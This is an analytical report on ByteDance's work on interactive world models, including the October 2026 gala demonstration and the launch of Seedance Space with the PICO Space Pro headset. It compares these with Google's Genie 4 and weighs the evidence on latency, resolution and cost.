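Xie and colleagues tested a complete system, with a headset connected to a remote H100 GPU. Eleven people tried to press a button, open a jar and turn a steering wheel in generated scenes. When the model followed their hands, they succeeded 71.2% of the time, against 3.0% when it had only a text prompt and their head movements. So people could do simple tasks in a generated world even with a delay of 1.4 seconds. But each task lasted only 8 seconds, and the picture deteriorated significantly after a few seconds. The researchers say the system lags far behind modern virtual reality in resolution,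 latency and stereo.

ByteDance's multimedia laboratory has another way to deliver spatial video. It records real events with several cameras and turns them into three-dimensional scenes made of small coloured blobs. The laboratory says it can deliver these scenes at under 30 megabits per second, according to Radiance Fields' *ByteDance MultiMedia Lab Builds a 4D Media System*. A device that receives such a scene can draw it from a new position without requesting another picture from a data centre, so the viewer's walking causes much less trouble. These scenes are recordings, however, and a generator would have to produce the same kind of output to gain this advantage.

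The largest cost is probably computing, because every user of an interactive world needs a separate stream, whereas many people can watch the same clip. Zhang and colleagues put this in a formula. If N users each want an amount α of live interactive video, the demand for generation is αN. For clips it is βN/m, where β is the amount each user wants and m is the average number of views per clip. With equal appetites and 100 views per clip, live video needs 100 times as much generation. (Shengshu sells live video generation, so it presents this as a business opportunity.)

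If 1% of the 2 million users Pico says it has served were online at once, their 20,000 streams at 1280 × 720 would occupy 160,000 H100s, based on ByteDance's 2025 figures. The smaller picture would take 20,000 H100s. Both numbers are for a flat view, without the second eye or the extra resolution. Newer chips and faster models will reduce them. The system in *ABot-World-0* runs on a single card, which gives an indication of how far they could fall if users can accept its delay.

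Live streams and short dramas, two of the uses that Bloomberg's sources mentioned, could be much cheaper than games because thousands of people could watch the same stream while one host steered the world. If the picture covered 180 degrees, each headset could handle its wearer's head turns by reprojection, and ByteDance would have to generate the video only once.

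## The stage demonstration of 11 October 2026

The public first saw a ByteDance world model on the evening of 11 October 2026, during 美好奇妙夜 (roughly, "Beautiful, Marvellous Night"), an annual variety gala staged by Douyin Group and Beijing's satellite television channel. Tim of the video channel 影视飓风 gave a technology talk about the model, which ByteDance was still developing. The gala had more than 60 acts, and TechWeb's *从舞台辅助到内容共创 AI如何点亮“美好奇妙夜”？* (2026) reports more than 230 million plays on the gala's live streams.

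### What Tim showed

In 梦瑶's account, published the next day, one sentence of text produced a room as a tiny person would see it. The user then boarded a paper plane and used a keyboard and mouse to fly it around the room. A request for a spoon produced one big enough for the tiny person to climb like a rock face. Drawing an "anywhere door", like the one in the *Doraemon* comics, connected the room to outer space.

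DoNews' *奇妙撑场，美好扩容，2026美好奇妙夜藏着什么新故事？* also mentions a famous scene from Stephen Chow's 1999 film *King of Comedy*, in which his character offers to support the woman he loves. According to the column, the scene once needed a dozen or so camera positions, but a filmmaker can now draw a path, presumably the camera's, and preview the scene in a virtual set.

According to the same column, Tim's demonstration covered firefighters rehearsing a rescue, self-driving cars facing rare emergencies, and robots practising before real work. In *2026美好奇妙夜*, 慢放 describes these uses as the technology's next step, so Tim may only have talked about them.

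新眸's *张一鸣的世界模型，藏不住了* (2026) relays a post on the social network Xiaohongshu in which a blogger called 橘AI also described visiting Tim's studio. Tim reportedly moved the camera freely through an old film, opened the anywhere door, and showed robots and self-driving cars learning in a virtual world. The blogger also mentioned doctors training in VR glasses. No other account of the demonstration covered here mentions a headset, and it isn't clear whether anybody wore one. The blogger did not name the model.

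### What each action would need

Most of these actions would need a world model if a user performed them freely. Prepared video clips could produce similar pictures.

| Action | Ability it would need | Easier way to get a similar picture |
|---|---|---|
| Making the room | Generating a scene from text | An ordinary image generator |
| Flying through it | A stable layout and a quick response to the controls | A clip with a camera path chosen in advance |
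| Creating the spoon | Adding an object while leaving the rest alone | Two clips joined as the spoon appears |
| Climbing the spoon | Tracking contact with a solid object | A clip of a tiny person climbing |
| Going through the door | Joining two scenes and preserving both | A cut between clips in the doorway |
| Moving the camera in *King of Comedy* | Working out how a filmed scene looks from new angles | A clip generated with the film as a reference |

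Seedance 2.5 could probably make most of the clips in the right-hand column, since it accepts reference videos and lets users plan a camera route. The best evidence of a world model would therefore be an unplanned action, such as a sudden turn that an audience member asked for, but none of the writers describes one.

The flight is a good test of whether the layout is stable only if the plane turns back to an area it has left. 梦瑶 writes that terrain and objects need to keep their relative positions from every angle, but this is a requirement for such a system, not a report of a check. TechWeb states that the world stayed spatially consistent in real time but doesn't describe a test either. Viewers would have learned a good deal from watching the plane return to a corner it had left for longer than the five-second window of ByteDance's 2025 model.

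The spoon is more demanding because the model receives the request partway through the video and has to add the new object to the next frames without redrawing the table around it. When the tiny person starts to climb, the hands have to touch the metal, and any part of the spoon that the body hides has to reappear unchanged. The published 2025 version for exploring worlds accepted only camera movements as live input, so adding a spoon live would be an advance. It would still be plausible, because Google's Genie 3 already let users add objects by prompt.

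慢放 writes that Tim made the person small and the objects large to show off the model's physics and real-time interaction. The scale makes contact easy to see, but it may also have made mistakes harder to notice, since nobody knows exactly how a thumb-sized person should climb cutlery. The choice also shows that Tim prepared the scene, so he or ByteDance could have tried many prompts and kept the one that worked best.

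Stepping through the door is comparatively easy to generate, because outer space doesn't have to match anything in the room. It is harder to show space through the open doorway in the right perspective as the viewer approaches, and harder still to show the same room when she returns, which the accounts do not mention her doing.

Training robots and cars requires much more, because the consequences of an action must be correct as well as believable. A robot that practised in a world where wet cups never slip would learn a bad grip. The low scores on the Apple-π physics benchmark suggest that video models are not yet reliable enough for this. No writer reports that a robot or car has learned anything in ByteDance's world. A clip generator can also help with such training, and according to 李, Tan Dai has said that robotics companies already use Seedance to produce training data.

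### Whether the model ran live

The published accounts do not establish whether the model ran live or Tim presented a recording, possibly edited. DoNews calls the item a 现场演示, an on-the-spot demonstration, and reports that Tim entered the description at the gala. 字母榜 writes that he showed "a video" in which a user makes the room and flies the plane. Both could be right, since Tim may have narrated a recording on stage. TechWeb reports that the gala was broadcast live, but live broadcasts often include recorded material.

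The coverage used "real-time" loosely, as another act shows. The dancer Yang Liping performed her peacock dance beside a digital peacock made with Seedance 2.5. TechWeb wrote that the bird followed every turn of her wrist in real time. But 慢放 explains that the team first recorded her hand movements, gave the recording to Seedance as a reference, and played the finished video on the big screen. 慢放's version is more credible because Seedance 2.5 makes finished clips. TechWeb used the same term for the world model, so its wording is weak evidence that the model ran in real time.

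The organisers did use some live technology on stage. For a song by Hu Yanbin, dancers reached into five laser beams while a camera tracked their movements and a program turned those movements into musical notes. The producers were therefore willing to risk a live failure, though such a program is far simpler than a world model.

The agreement between the articles is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the writers may well have worked from the same publicity material. TechWeb and 慢放 both write, in almost the same words, that AI did not upstage the dancer but added a layer of expression. DoNews and 慢放 both list fire rescue, driverless cars and robot training, in that order.

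梦瑶's article includes short animated clips of the plane, the spoon and the door. The clips don't show what happened between these moments, and animated images often drop frames, so they can't be used to measure speed. An unbroken shot of Tim's hands and the screen would be much better evidence. In a recording at 50 frames per second, each frame lasts 20 milliseconds, so a viewer could measure the response time by counting the frames between a key press and the plane's turn. The result would include the stage screen's delay, but it would easily distinguish a tenth of a second from a full second.

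None of these accounts gives a frame rate, latency, resolution or session length measured at the demonstration. The frame rate and latency in 新眸's column are the figures from Bloomberg's source. The picture on stage does not reliably indicate the model's resolution. According to 慢放, Volcano Engine supplied the gala with software that converts 720p or 1080p material to 8K or even 16K for a 20-metre screen. If the organisers used it for Tim's item, the picture could have looked sharp even if the model's output resolution was fairly low.

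Session length matters because generated worlds tend to deteriorate as they run. The plane, the spoon and the door could have come from three separate sessions of less than a minute each, which is within the range of ByteDance's 2025 research. Even a long, unedited live run for one presenter would not show how much it costs to serve many customers.

### Generated video or 3D geometry

The demonstration could have worked in two ways. In the first, a video model generates each frame as a picture, and the room exists only in the frames and in what the model retains of them. In the second, AI builds the room and the spoon as explicit 3D geometry, and a conventional game engine draws them from the user's position. A physics engine, the part of the software that calculates collisions, keeps the climber from falling through the spoon. With this method, objects stay in place automatically, and a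 door into another scene is an ordinary video-game effect.

Some of the coverage suggests that the model uses 3D geometry. 慢放 praises its "physics engine", TechWeb describes a three-dimensional space, and 梦瑶 lists 3D scene generation and reconstruction among the model's abilities. ByteDance also has many of the parts for a geometry-based system. 李 lists Depth Anything 3, which recovers 3D structure from images or video, and Seed3D 2.0, a 3D object generator that Seed released in April. 字母榜 notes that users can load Seed3D's objects into Isaac Sim, Nvidia's robot simulator, and test physical actions on them. 影眸科技, a company ByteDance has invested in, released a system on 1 September that turns a picture of a scene into separate 3D objects.

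But writers often use these terms loosely, and a good video model also makes a place seem solid. TechWeb writes that the model generates the world in response to each action, which sounds more like video. The *King of Comedy* scene also suggests video, because actors' faces and clothes are much harder to rebuild as solid objects than a spoon is. ByteDance could also have combined a game engine with a video model, as in *Matrix-Game 4.0*. The descriptions fit all of these possibilities.

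In a headset, it would matter a great deal whether the frames came from explicit geometry or a video model. Explicit geometry would remove much of the delay problem for looking and walking around, but then the demonstration would not be an example of real-time video generation. If the frames did come from a video model, the hardest parts of the headset version were still missing, because Tim's audience saw a flat picture controlled by keyboard and mouse.

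### Whether it was the model Bloomberg described

The timing suggests that the two models are the same. Tim gave his talk five weeks after Bloomberg's report, in the month Bloomberg's sources had named for a possible launch. Both models make worlds that respond to their users and have uses in entertainment. ByteDance is also short of computing capacity, according to reporting in November, so it would be a little surprising if it were developing two models for much the same purpose.

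In a column about Zhang Yiming's project, 字母榜 called the demonstration the first glimpse of ByteDance's world model. 新眸 also linked the demonstration to the September reports. Neither cites a source who confirmed the link, and both seem to have inferred it from the same public facts, so their agreement adds little evidence.

The keyboard and mouse are only weak evidence against a match. Developers commonly test headset systems on a monitor, and a mouse can turn the view much as head movement would. A television audience would have seen a flat picture in any case.

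It is harder to explain why none of the gala articles connects the world model with Seedance, the reported basis of the model Bloomberg described. Writers credited Seedance 2.5 with the peacock, ByteDance's coding tool TRAE with the laser instrument, and the chatbot Doubao with the idea for another song. Linking the world model to ByteDance's best-known video model would also have made good publicity. The company may have been saving the details for a launch.

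It is also possible that Tim showed the work of several teams. The room and the spoon would suit Fan Haoqi's 3D simulation group. The *King of Comedy* scene could have come from the video team, and the robot scenes from the groups that work on robot models. A presenter could easily introduce all of this as one "world model", especially if the model had no name.

Tim probably showed a flat-screen version of the project Bloomberg described, perhaps with material from other teams, though the evidence is circumstantial. Even if the match were confirmed, details of one would not necessarily apply to the other. Bloomberg's figure of 0.05 seconds could describe a different version from the one used for the paper plane, and the spoon on stage does not show that someone wearing a Pico headset could reach out and grab one.

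## What ByteDance launched on 2 December 2026

ByteDance is not known to have publicly released an interactive world model by 6 December 2026. Chinese and English news coverage from 15 November onwards has turned up no announcement of one for Pico's headsets, the chatbot Doubao, the video-making app Jimeng or the cloud business Volcano Engine. The press covered the September story so widely that it probably would have noticed a full launch, though it could have missed a small trial in Jimeng or with a few Volcano Engine customers. On 29 October, 字母榜 still described the model as forthcoming.

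On 2 December, at an event in Beijing, ByteDance launched Seedance Space, which generates video, and the PICO Space Pro, the headset for watching it. At least one outlet, the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, took Seedance Space to be the model from the September story, writing that the headset did carry the new "world model" of earlier leaks (爱范儿's *「豆包版 Vision Pro」发布，能超越苹果吗？* (2026)). But the article cites nobody at ByteDance for the link, and it describes Seedance Space as a generator of immersive video. It also seems to misplace the fast-focusing lens, one of the headset's main components. It puts the lens among those the wearer looks through, while the launch text published by 辛 puts it in the cameras that film the real room. So the article is weak evidence that the two models are the same.

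ByteDance may have set out to build the interactive model Bloomberg described and launched Seedance Space because that part was ready, or Seedance Space may have been a separate project from the start. Either would explain why the two share a base, a headset and an interest in short dramas.

Seed also still had until 31 December to meet the deadline that 36Kr reported in June. 字母榜 describes the goal as releasing a world model that performs on a par with Genie 3. Seedance Space would be an odd way to meet that goal, because it is not known to respond to a user's controls as Genie 3 does.

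### The postponed headset

Pico postponed the headset on 24 August, nine days before the planned unveiling. It cited "an exciting new opportunity" and a major software upgrade, 李 reports. According to Road to VR's *Pico Space Pro Clears FCC Following Cancelled September Reveal*, Pico also expanded a closed test programme and offered selected applicants pre-production headsets and software.

No known source identifies the opportunity as Seedance Space, although the dates would fit. Seed had released Seedance 2.5, the basis of Seedance Space, 24 days before the postponement, so Pico's staff could have seen in August what the new version might do in a headset. The launch came 100 days after the postponement.

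Other software would also fit. The finished headset has a version of Doubao that can process what the wearer sees and carry out more than 300 system commands. It also has tools that build 3D apps from written requests. Li Xiaokai, who runs Pico, told 智东西 and other outlets after the launch that his team had worked closely with Seed on those tools. Companies also often blame software for delays that have other causes.

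Li said the headset industry's biggest challenges were "5C": content, content, content, comfort and cost. This helps to explain why a video generator was useful to Pico, since people who buy a headset soon run out of things to watch. A generator that makes films in advance can fill a catalogue before the first customer uses the headset. An interactive model whose worlds lost coherence after a minute would do little to solve the shortage, even if that minute was impressive.

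### What goes in and what comes out

Most buyers will use Seedance Space through an app called PICO Story. According to 凤凰网科技, the user picks a template and then describes the characters, setting and plot aloud. Lignel lists three uses from Pico's product page: making an immersive scene from one sentence, turning real footage into a new setting, and converting a classic film into an immersive version, optionally with the user placed in a scene beside the stars.

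In all three cases the user supplies the material first and watches the result afterwards. Speech replaces a typed prompt. In the model Bloomberg described, by contrast, the wearer uses her voice to change a world she is already in. ByteDance has not said how long a PICO Story user must wait for a video.

PICO Story Studio is for professionals and runs on a computer. It manages source material, generates several clips, helps the editor join them and previews the result in a headset. Joining clips probably matters a great deal. Seedance 2.5 makes at most 30 seconds of video at a time, and ByteDance hasn't disclosed the limit for Seedance Space. If the limit is the same, a 20-minute film needs at least 40 clips with matching faces, rooms and light.

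The depth in the finished 180-degree video comes from the difference between the two eyes' images. With eyes about 6.3 centimetres apart, the directions from each eye to an object differ by about 3.6 degrees for a chair 1 metre away and about 0.36 degrees for a tree 10 metres away. The generator has to keep this offset correct for everything in the scene in every frame, because a chair whose offset wavers will seem to slide back and forth.

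A model can produce a view for each eye by generating both, or by generating one and deriving the other from it. According to the launch text, Seedance Space generates a separate picture for each eye. This suggests that the model generates both views itself, though marketing text could describe a derived second view in the same words.

The headset has another 3D feature that is easy to confuse with Seedance Space. It converts flat films to 3D in real time, entirely on the device, but it only adds depth to existing pictures.

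### The "16K" claim

Pico advertises the videos as "16K-class" at the centre of the frame and attributes this to a projection it calls FW-EAC. A projection is a rule for flattening a sphere into the rectangle of a video file, as a map flattens the globe. The simplest projection gives every row the same number of pixels, so the small patch of sky directly overhead gets as many as a strip along the whole horizon.

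EAC normally stands for "equi-angular cubemap", a format that Google introduced for 360-degree video in 2017. A cubemap projects the scene onto the faces of a cube around the viewer. On a plain cube face, a pixel at distance x from the centre, with the edge at x = 1, shows the scene at an angle θ from straight ahead, where x = tan θ. The number of pixels per degree is therefore proportional to 1/cos²θ, which makes the edge of the face, at 45 degrees, twice as dense as the centre. A viewer who mostly looks straight ahead would benefit more from a denser centre. EAC spaces the pixels evenly by angle instead (x = θ/45°), so each degree along the middle of the face gets the same number.

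FW means "forward-weighted". If Pico uses EAC in the usual sense, its version presumably starts from this even spacing and moves pixels from the sides to the front. ByteDance has published no technical report, so the exact layout is unknown, but a hypothetical example shows how many pixels such a scheme could save. If the middle 60 degrees got 45 pixels per degree and the other 120 degrees got 15, both horizontally and vertically, the picture would be 60 × 45 + 120 × 15 = 4,500 pixels wide and equally high, or about 20 million pixels for each eye. At 45 pixels per degree throughout, it would be 8,100 pixels each way, or about 66 million.

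The launch text qualifies the slogan, giving the sharpness as "about 16K equivalent" at the centre. A 16K picture is usually 16,384 pixels wide, so wrapped around a full circle it has 16,384 ÷ 360 ≈ 45.5 pixels per degree. Pico's developer site gives the headset's sharpness as 40 pixels per degree, rising to 45 at the centre of the view. Pico has not explained the claim, but judging from these figures, it probably means that the middle of a Seedance Space video is as sharp as the middle of a 16K panorama, which is about as sharp as the headset can show. If so, the video file could be much less than 16,384 pixels wide.

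爱范儿 reads the figure differently, as up to 8K for each eye and 16K for the two together. That would be consistent with Pico's launch text, which adds the headset's two 4K displays together in the same way and calls them 8K-class. Spread evenly over 180 degrees, 8,192 pixels also come to 45.5 per degree. The two readings therefore imply the same sharpness in front of the viewer and differ mainly at the sides, where an evenly spread 8K picture would be much sharper. The words "at the centre" favour the first reading.

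A buyer can't tell from either reading how much real detail the model generates. A frame of 8,192 × 8,192 pixels for each eye has more than 30 times as many pixels as a full-HD frame. The easiest way to produce one would be to generate a smaller picture and enlarge it with a second model, but faces could then look soft or waxy despite the high resolution.

Lignel writes that the projection concentrates detail where the viewer is looking. In a finished file, that can only mean where the maker expects her to look, because the pixels are fixed before she puts the headset on. The headset tracks her eyes, and 智东西 reports that it sharpens the part of the display she is looking at, but it can't restore detail that the file lacks. A viewer who looks at the far left of the half-sphere should therefore see a softer picture than she would straight ahead.

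### Looking around without walking

A 180-degree video stores a colour C(θ, φ, t) for each eye, for every direction (θ, φ) and time t. When the viewer turns her head, the headset looks up the colours for the new directions without using the AI model, so a finished video can feel responsive.

Walking changes the position she looks from, and C does not include position. The file does not record how the room looks from one step further forward. Its two images show the room from slightly different points, so software could use them to estimate distances and imitate a small head movement. After a full step, however, she should see the far side of the table and the floor behind it, which neither image contains.

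A viewer facing forward can turn only 37.5 degrees to either side before the edge of the half-sphere comes into view, because the PICO Space Pro already shows 52.5 degrees to each side, or 105 degrees in total. Depth also weakens towards the sides if the video imitates an ordinary pair of fixed cameras. Seen from an angle θ to one side, two cameras a distance b apart are effectively only b cos θ apart, so half the depth effect is left at 60 degrees and none at 90. Pico has not said whether Seedance Space uses a different arrangement to avoid this.

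The viewer can't change what happens either. If a character drops a cup after ten seconds, he drops it every time, and the viewer can't catch it.

Pico did present content that people can move through, but according to the launch text it used a different technique, 4D Gaussian splatting. This reconstructs a real performance as three-dimensional data that changes over time, so that the user can walk into a concert. ByteDance's multimedia laboratory used the same general technique for its scenes of coloured blobs. Pico also announced an interactive experience, made with ByteDance's charity arm and the Old Summer Palace in Beijing, that uses Gaussian splatting to show two of the palace's ruins beside their appearance in 1765. Pico doesn't mention Seedance Space in connection with either in the text.

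Pico also did not use AI to make the landscapes that wearers can display in place of the room around them. According to 爱范儿, the company stressed that it had filmed all of them in real places to keep the texture of the real world. This was a sensible choice for scenery that people may have around them for hours. It also suggests that Pico did not yet want to rely on generated surroundings for everyday use.

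### Apps and games from a sentence

Pico also launched tools that make interactive 3D content from a written or spoken request. 智东西 reports that they can make apps, small games, models and immersive scenes, each from one sentence. The main tool for developers is PICO CLI, a program controlled with typed commands. According to Pico's developer site, an AI coding agent can use it to set up, build, debug and release a spatial app. The launch text calls this "vibe coding", the usual name for programming by describing the result in ordinary language.

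Unlike a video model, these tools use AI only to build the app, by writing its code and making its 3D objects. When someone runs the app, the headset draws the objects as a conventional game engine would, so she can walk around a table and find a cup where she left it. The app doesn't need a data centre to generate each frame.

In exchange for this stability, the app can do only what its code allows. If the wearer asks for a giant spoon in a generated room, as in Tim's demonstration, an ordinary app can't supply one unless its author planned for the request. An agent could add one by revising the code, but that is closer to publishing a new version of the app than to changing the world while the wearer is in it. A world model would have to produce the spoon in the next few frames.

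These tools were the closest thing launched in December to the interactive virtual worlds for games that Bloomberg's sources had described. The model Bloomberg reported on was supposed to generate the world as video while the user was inside it. An app made with PICO CLI instead uses a conventional program to update the world, so the app is not a world model in the sense used here.

Two titles in the launch line-up could also mislead. The list of games includes 不问凡尘, which Pico calls an "AI interactive experience" without explaining what the AI does. The launch text describes a coming *Black Mirror* project as an experience with interactive play, part of a virtual reality games partnership with the rights company Banijay Rights, but several outlets called it a spatial version of the television series. No source says that a model would generate the world during play, so the interaction could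 come entirely from ordinary game design.

### Fifty hours of video

Pico promised more than 3,000 minutes (50 hours) of immersive video at launch and at least another hour every day, a rate that would double the library by late January 2027. The company lists the genres as nature documentary, science fiction, history, music and short drama. If all the work had started on the day of the postponement, Pico and its partners would have had to finish 30 minutes of video a day for the launch library. That is half the rate Pico now promises, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

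It is less clear what the total includes. 李, reporting from the event, describes all 3,000 minutes as AI-generated. The launch text says that Pico "expects" the launch content made with Seedance Space to exceed 3,000 minutes, and it names three 180-degree stories, among them 万妖图录传 and 风水天师. It lists two other works separately from the generated videos: a 360-degree film from the *Three-Body* science fiction franchise, directed by Lu Beike, and an enhanced version of the BBC's *Planet Earth III*. Lignel, citing the Chinese news site The Paper, groups both with the short dramas as the first partner projects. Readers might therefore take them for examples of what Seedance Space can generate, but the launch text does not support that. Nobody appears to have published an independent count of the library.

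The presenters also said that a 20-minute film made with Seedance Space costs one fifteenth as much and takes one fifth as long as one made with conventional shooting and computer graphics. A film that would otherwise cost 1.5 million yuan and take ten weeks would then cost 100,000 yuan and take two. The cost of each day's work would therefore fall to a third (1/15 ÷ 1/5 = 1/3). Most of that reduction would presumably come from not needing actors, sets and cameras.

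ByteDance gave no breakdown of these figures. They depend heavily on the film chosen for comparison, because a fantasy with dragons costs much more to shoot in stereo than a conversation in a kitchen. They also depend on how many failed clips the makers discarded, and on whether the makers paid a market price for computing or used ByteDance's machines for free. Outsiders can't recalculate the figures, because neither PICO Story nor PICO Story Studio had a published price for generation.

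Some saving is plausible, because immersive film normally needs special cameras and long work to join and correct the pictures, and a generator avoids both. The exact fractions deserve little weight until an outside studio publishes its accounts.

### Price and access

The PICO Space Pro went on sale in China at 5 p.m. on launch day. The 256 GB version has a list price of 15,999 yuan, and the 512 GB version costs 17,499 yuan. Many headlines used the introductory price of 13,499 yuan (about $2,000), as did TechNode's *ByteDance’s PICO launches Space Pro headset with separate computing unit* (2026). That offer applied to the 256 GB version and included a set of accessories with controllers. According to the launch text, Pico limited it to 1,000 headsets a day for five days, or at most 5,000 in total.

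The headset's list price is about $2,400. Hayden (2026), in *Pico's Vision Pro Competitor Launches Outside of China Next Year*, compares this with $3,700 for Apple's Vision Pro and $1,800 for Samsung's Galaxy XR in the United States. The comparison is rough because the Chinese price includes value-added tax. Businesses pay 25,000 or 26,000 yuan for a separate enterprise version.

Pico plans to sell the headset abroad in 2027. Skarredghost (2026), in *Pico unveils the Space Pro*, expects this early in the year, while Hayden says only "sometime" that year and that the regions are unclear. Pico usually sells in 14 European countries and parts of Asia. The American communications regulator has also cleared the headset, which removes one obstacle to selling it in the United States but doesn't commit Pico to doing so. ByteDance has not said whether buyers abroad will get Seedance Space with the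 headset.

For now, people outside China have no official way to try the model, and people in China need the headset to watch the results as intended. ByteDance has not announced an API, which would let other companies use Seedance Space in their own software. 李 mentions a link with Volcano Ark, Volcano Engine's platform for offering AI models to businesses, but describes it as a partnership on copyright. Volcano Ark added a smaller Seedance 2.0 model in June, so it would be the natural place for an API if ByteDance offered one.

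This closed arrangement makes the model hard for outsiders to judge. Researchers can't run the same prompts through Seedance Space and a rival, measure how long each video takes, or check whether the left-eye and right-eye views match. They have to rely on what Pico selects for its library and what headset owners share.

### An expensive headset for a cheap-hardware plan

The PICO Space Pro is a complex and expensive headset, although Bloomberg described a plan to make headsets simpler and cheaper by doing the heavy computing in the cloud. 智东西 reports that Pico calls it a product made "regardless of cost". The part on the wearer's head weighs 264 grams and contains two displays with about 27 million pixels in total. An optical cable connects it to a separate 390-gram computing unit, which holds the battery and two processors. The processors are a new 3-nanometre Qualcomm chip and PICO Luna,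 which Pico designed to handle 13 sensors.

ByteDance has not said whether Seedance Space runs on the headset, in the computing unit or on its servers, but the servers are by far the most likely. The computing unit has 16 GB of memory, shared among the operating system, apps and graphics, which is far too little for a large video generator. In late 2025, Seedance researchers debated whether a future model should have 100 or 200 billion parameters. Even at half a byte per parameter, the smaller model would need 50 GB. ByteDance has not published the size of Seedance 2.5, and a much smaller version might fit, though probably not at the quality Pico advertises.

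Power consumption leads to the same conclusion. The battery holds 54 watt-hours and lasts for 2 to 2.5 hours of typical use, so the whole device draws roughly 25 watts. An Nvidia H100, the chip ByteDance used to run its real-time model in 2025, can draw 700 watts, which would drain the battery in less than five minutes.

The strong local chips serve other purposes, such as running games, tracking the eyes and hands, converting flat films and showing the real room with little delay. A headset would still need much of this if a data centre generated its worlds, because it would have to follow the wearer's head and adjust each picture before showing it. Pico says it worked on the underlying technology for four years, so it must have made many of the expensive decisions long before the September report.

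The headset's hardware doesn't obviously rule out the interactive model. It accepts wireless video from a PC at up to 600 megabits per second, so it should be able to play a stream from a data centre if the internet connection is good enough. ByteDance could add the model in a software update, or keep the cheap hardware for a later and simpler headset, but it has announced neither. The launch is evidence against the idea in the reported plan that generated worlds would make this generation of headsets cheap.

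| | The model in Bloomberg's September report | Seedance Space and the PICO Space Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time generation | Yes | Undisclosed; the launch reports do not describe it as real-time |
| Interactive | Worlds respond to the wearer's voice or movements | No known control over events; the viewer can look around a finished video |
| Frame rate | 20 frames per second | Undisclosed; the display refreshes at 90 Hz |
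| Latency | About 0.05 seconds | Undisclosed; Pico's 10 milliseconds describe the headset, not the model |
| Place of generation | The cloud | Undisclosed; very probably ByteDance's servers |
| Headset cost | Simpler and cheaper devices | 15,999 yuan, or 13,499 in a limited first sale |
| Date | As soon as October, with a warning that plans could change | 2 December 2026, in China only |

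## How rival real-time world models compare

Seed's leaders chose Google's Genie 3 as the benchmark for their own world model. Genie 3 generates interactive worlds at 720p and 24 frames per second, keeps them consistent for minutes and lets users change them with text, according to NeurIPS's *Keynote #9 Genie 3*. Google announced its successor on 27 October 2026 (28 October in China). *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) presents a real-time simulator with its own sound, steered by Google's Gemini models. The announcement came 16 days after ByteDance's stage demonstration and two months before Seed's deadline for matching Genie 3, so ByteDance could meet that deadline and still be a generation behind Google.

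The field as a whole is harder to rank. Google researchers told the German technology site heise that companies use the name "world model" for very different things, so direct comparison is hardly possible. They likened the state of the field to that of language models in 2021 (heise's *Like 2021 with LLMs*). For a headset, where a system stores its world between frames matters more than most other differences. Genie 4 stores it in the frames and in whatever the model retains of them. Other systems store it in program code or 3D geometry. This choice largely determines how long their worlds last and what a user can change.

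### Genie 4

A session begins with a text description or an image. The user then moves around with a keyboard and mouse and, while the world runs, can type further instructions to change the weather, move the camera, or add a person or an object. The examples in Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* include a ski race, a pond with an empty rowing boat, and a first-person flight on a dragon's back.

Genie 3 already accepted text during a session, but Genie 4 relies on it much more. The basic formula for a real-time world model has a fixed prompt c, but Genie 4's prompt can change at any time, so c becomes c_t, the instruction in force when the model generates frame t. 郑佳美 (2026), in *拉爆游戏引擎？深度拆解 Genie 4*, explains why this is difficult. For example, a simulated robot may have picked up a piece in a board game when a new instruction tells it to put the piece on a particular square. The model has to redirect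 the arm without disturbing the other pieces or losing the hand's grip, and it can't redraw earlier frames to make the new movement fit.

Genie 4 is also Google's first real-time world model to generate sound. It adds background noise without being prompted, and its characters can talk to one another or to the user. The sound has to match unplanned events as they happen, such as a car hitting a wall. Google DeepMind lists the accuracy of live audio as an open research problem.

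Google's *Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API* (2026) lists Genie 4's resolution as 720p. Google DeepMind's page gives no frame rate or latency, but according to the page, all its recordings show real-time interaction with a keyboard, mouse and text prompts, and Google shortened them. This is more than anyone at ByteDance has said about the paper plane and the spoon, though Google chose which recordings to publish and where to cut them.

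A picture 1,280 pixels wide would have about 12 pixels per degree if stretched across the PICO Space Pro's 105-degree view, while the headset can show 40 to 45. Genie 4 also produces one flat view, and Google DeepMind's page doesn't mention headsets. So Google is ahead of ByteDance in releasing an interactive world, but it has not shown that it can generate one suitable for a headset.

### A second model that directs

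The largest change from Genie 3 to Genie 4 is that another AI model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, takes part in every complicated scene. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) explains that Gemini breaks the user's goal into smaller steps. While Genie 4 generates the scene, Gemini keeps checking the pictures to see whether each step has happened. If the user asks for something unexpected, Gemini changes the remaining steps.

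In one of Google's examples, a robot arm releases liquid into a laboratory plate and sets off tiny sparks. Gemini might split this into lowering the arm, releasing a drop and starting the sparks. Without a plan, a model that works frame by frame could easily produce the sparks before the drop lands.

Google has tried the same arrangement for robotics. The larger Gemini 4 Argon writes a plan, and Genie 4 receives the steps as text captions while the simulation runs. In one demonstration, a simulated Apollo humanoid robot played a board game while receiving new instructions.

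郑佳美 points out that Google has not published Genie 4's network design or explained how the captions enter it. The article raises two problems that any such pairing has to solve, including any that ByteDance might build.

One difficulty is timing, because Genie 4 has to produce frames continuously, while Gemini needs longer to examine a scene and decide what should happen next. Waiting for each decision would freeze the world, but if the world keeps running, a decision can be out of date when it arrives. In 郑佳美's example, Gemini detects a red light and instructs a motorcycle to slow down, but the motorcycle has moved on by then. At 50 kilometres per hour it covers about 7 metres in half a second, which could put it past the stop line. The software could attach a time and a condition to each instruction and discard instructions that no longer apply, although Google has not said whether it does.

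The other problem is more serious for anyone who wants to train robots. Gemini's instruction influences what Genie 4 draws, and Gemini then uses the drawing to judge whether the action succeeded. If the instruction is to fill the plate, Genie 4 may draw a full plate even when the arm was in the wrong place and would have spilled the liquid on the table in a real laboratory. Gemini would then count the action as a success. The two models can confirm each other's mistakes because neither calculates where the liquid went.

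This matters less for games, since players often want the spell to work. A live-stream host who asks for a dragon to land on a roof probably doesn't care whether the roof could bear its weight.

ByteDance has candidates for Gemini's role. 字母榜 lists the company's SeedRealtime model among the parts it could use for a world model. SeedRealtime handles sound, video and text together and can listen while it speaks. It could take spoken instructions and decide when a character should answer. No source reports that ByteDance has connected it to the reported model or to the one shown in October.

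### One minute at a time

Google DeepMind says Genie 4 supports "around a minute" of continuous interaction. When the model was announced, Gangwar reported that scenes stay consistent for up to two minutes, twice as long as with Genie 3. The two figures can't describe the same version, because a scene can't stay consistent for longer than the session lasts. Early testers may have had a version with longer sessions, but Google DeepMind's own page is the better guide to what users get now.

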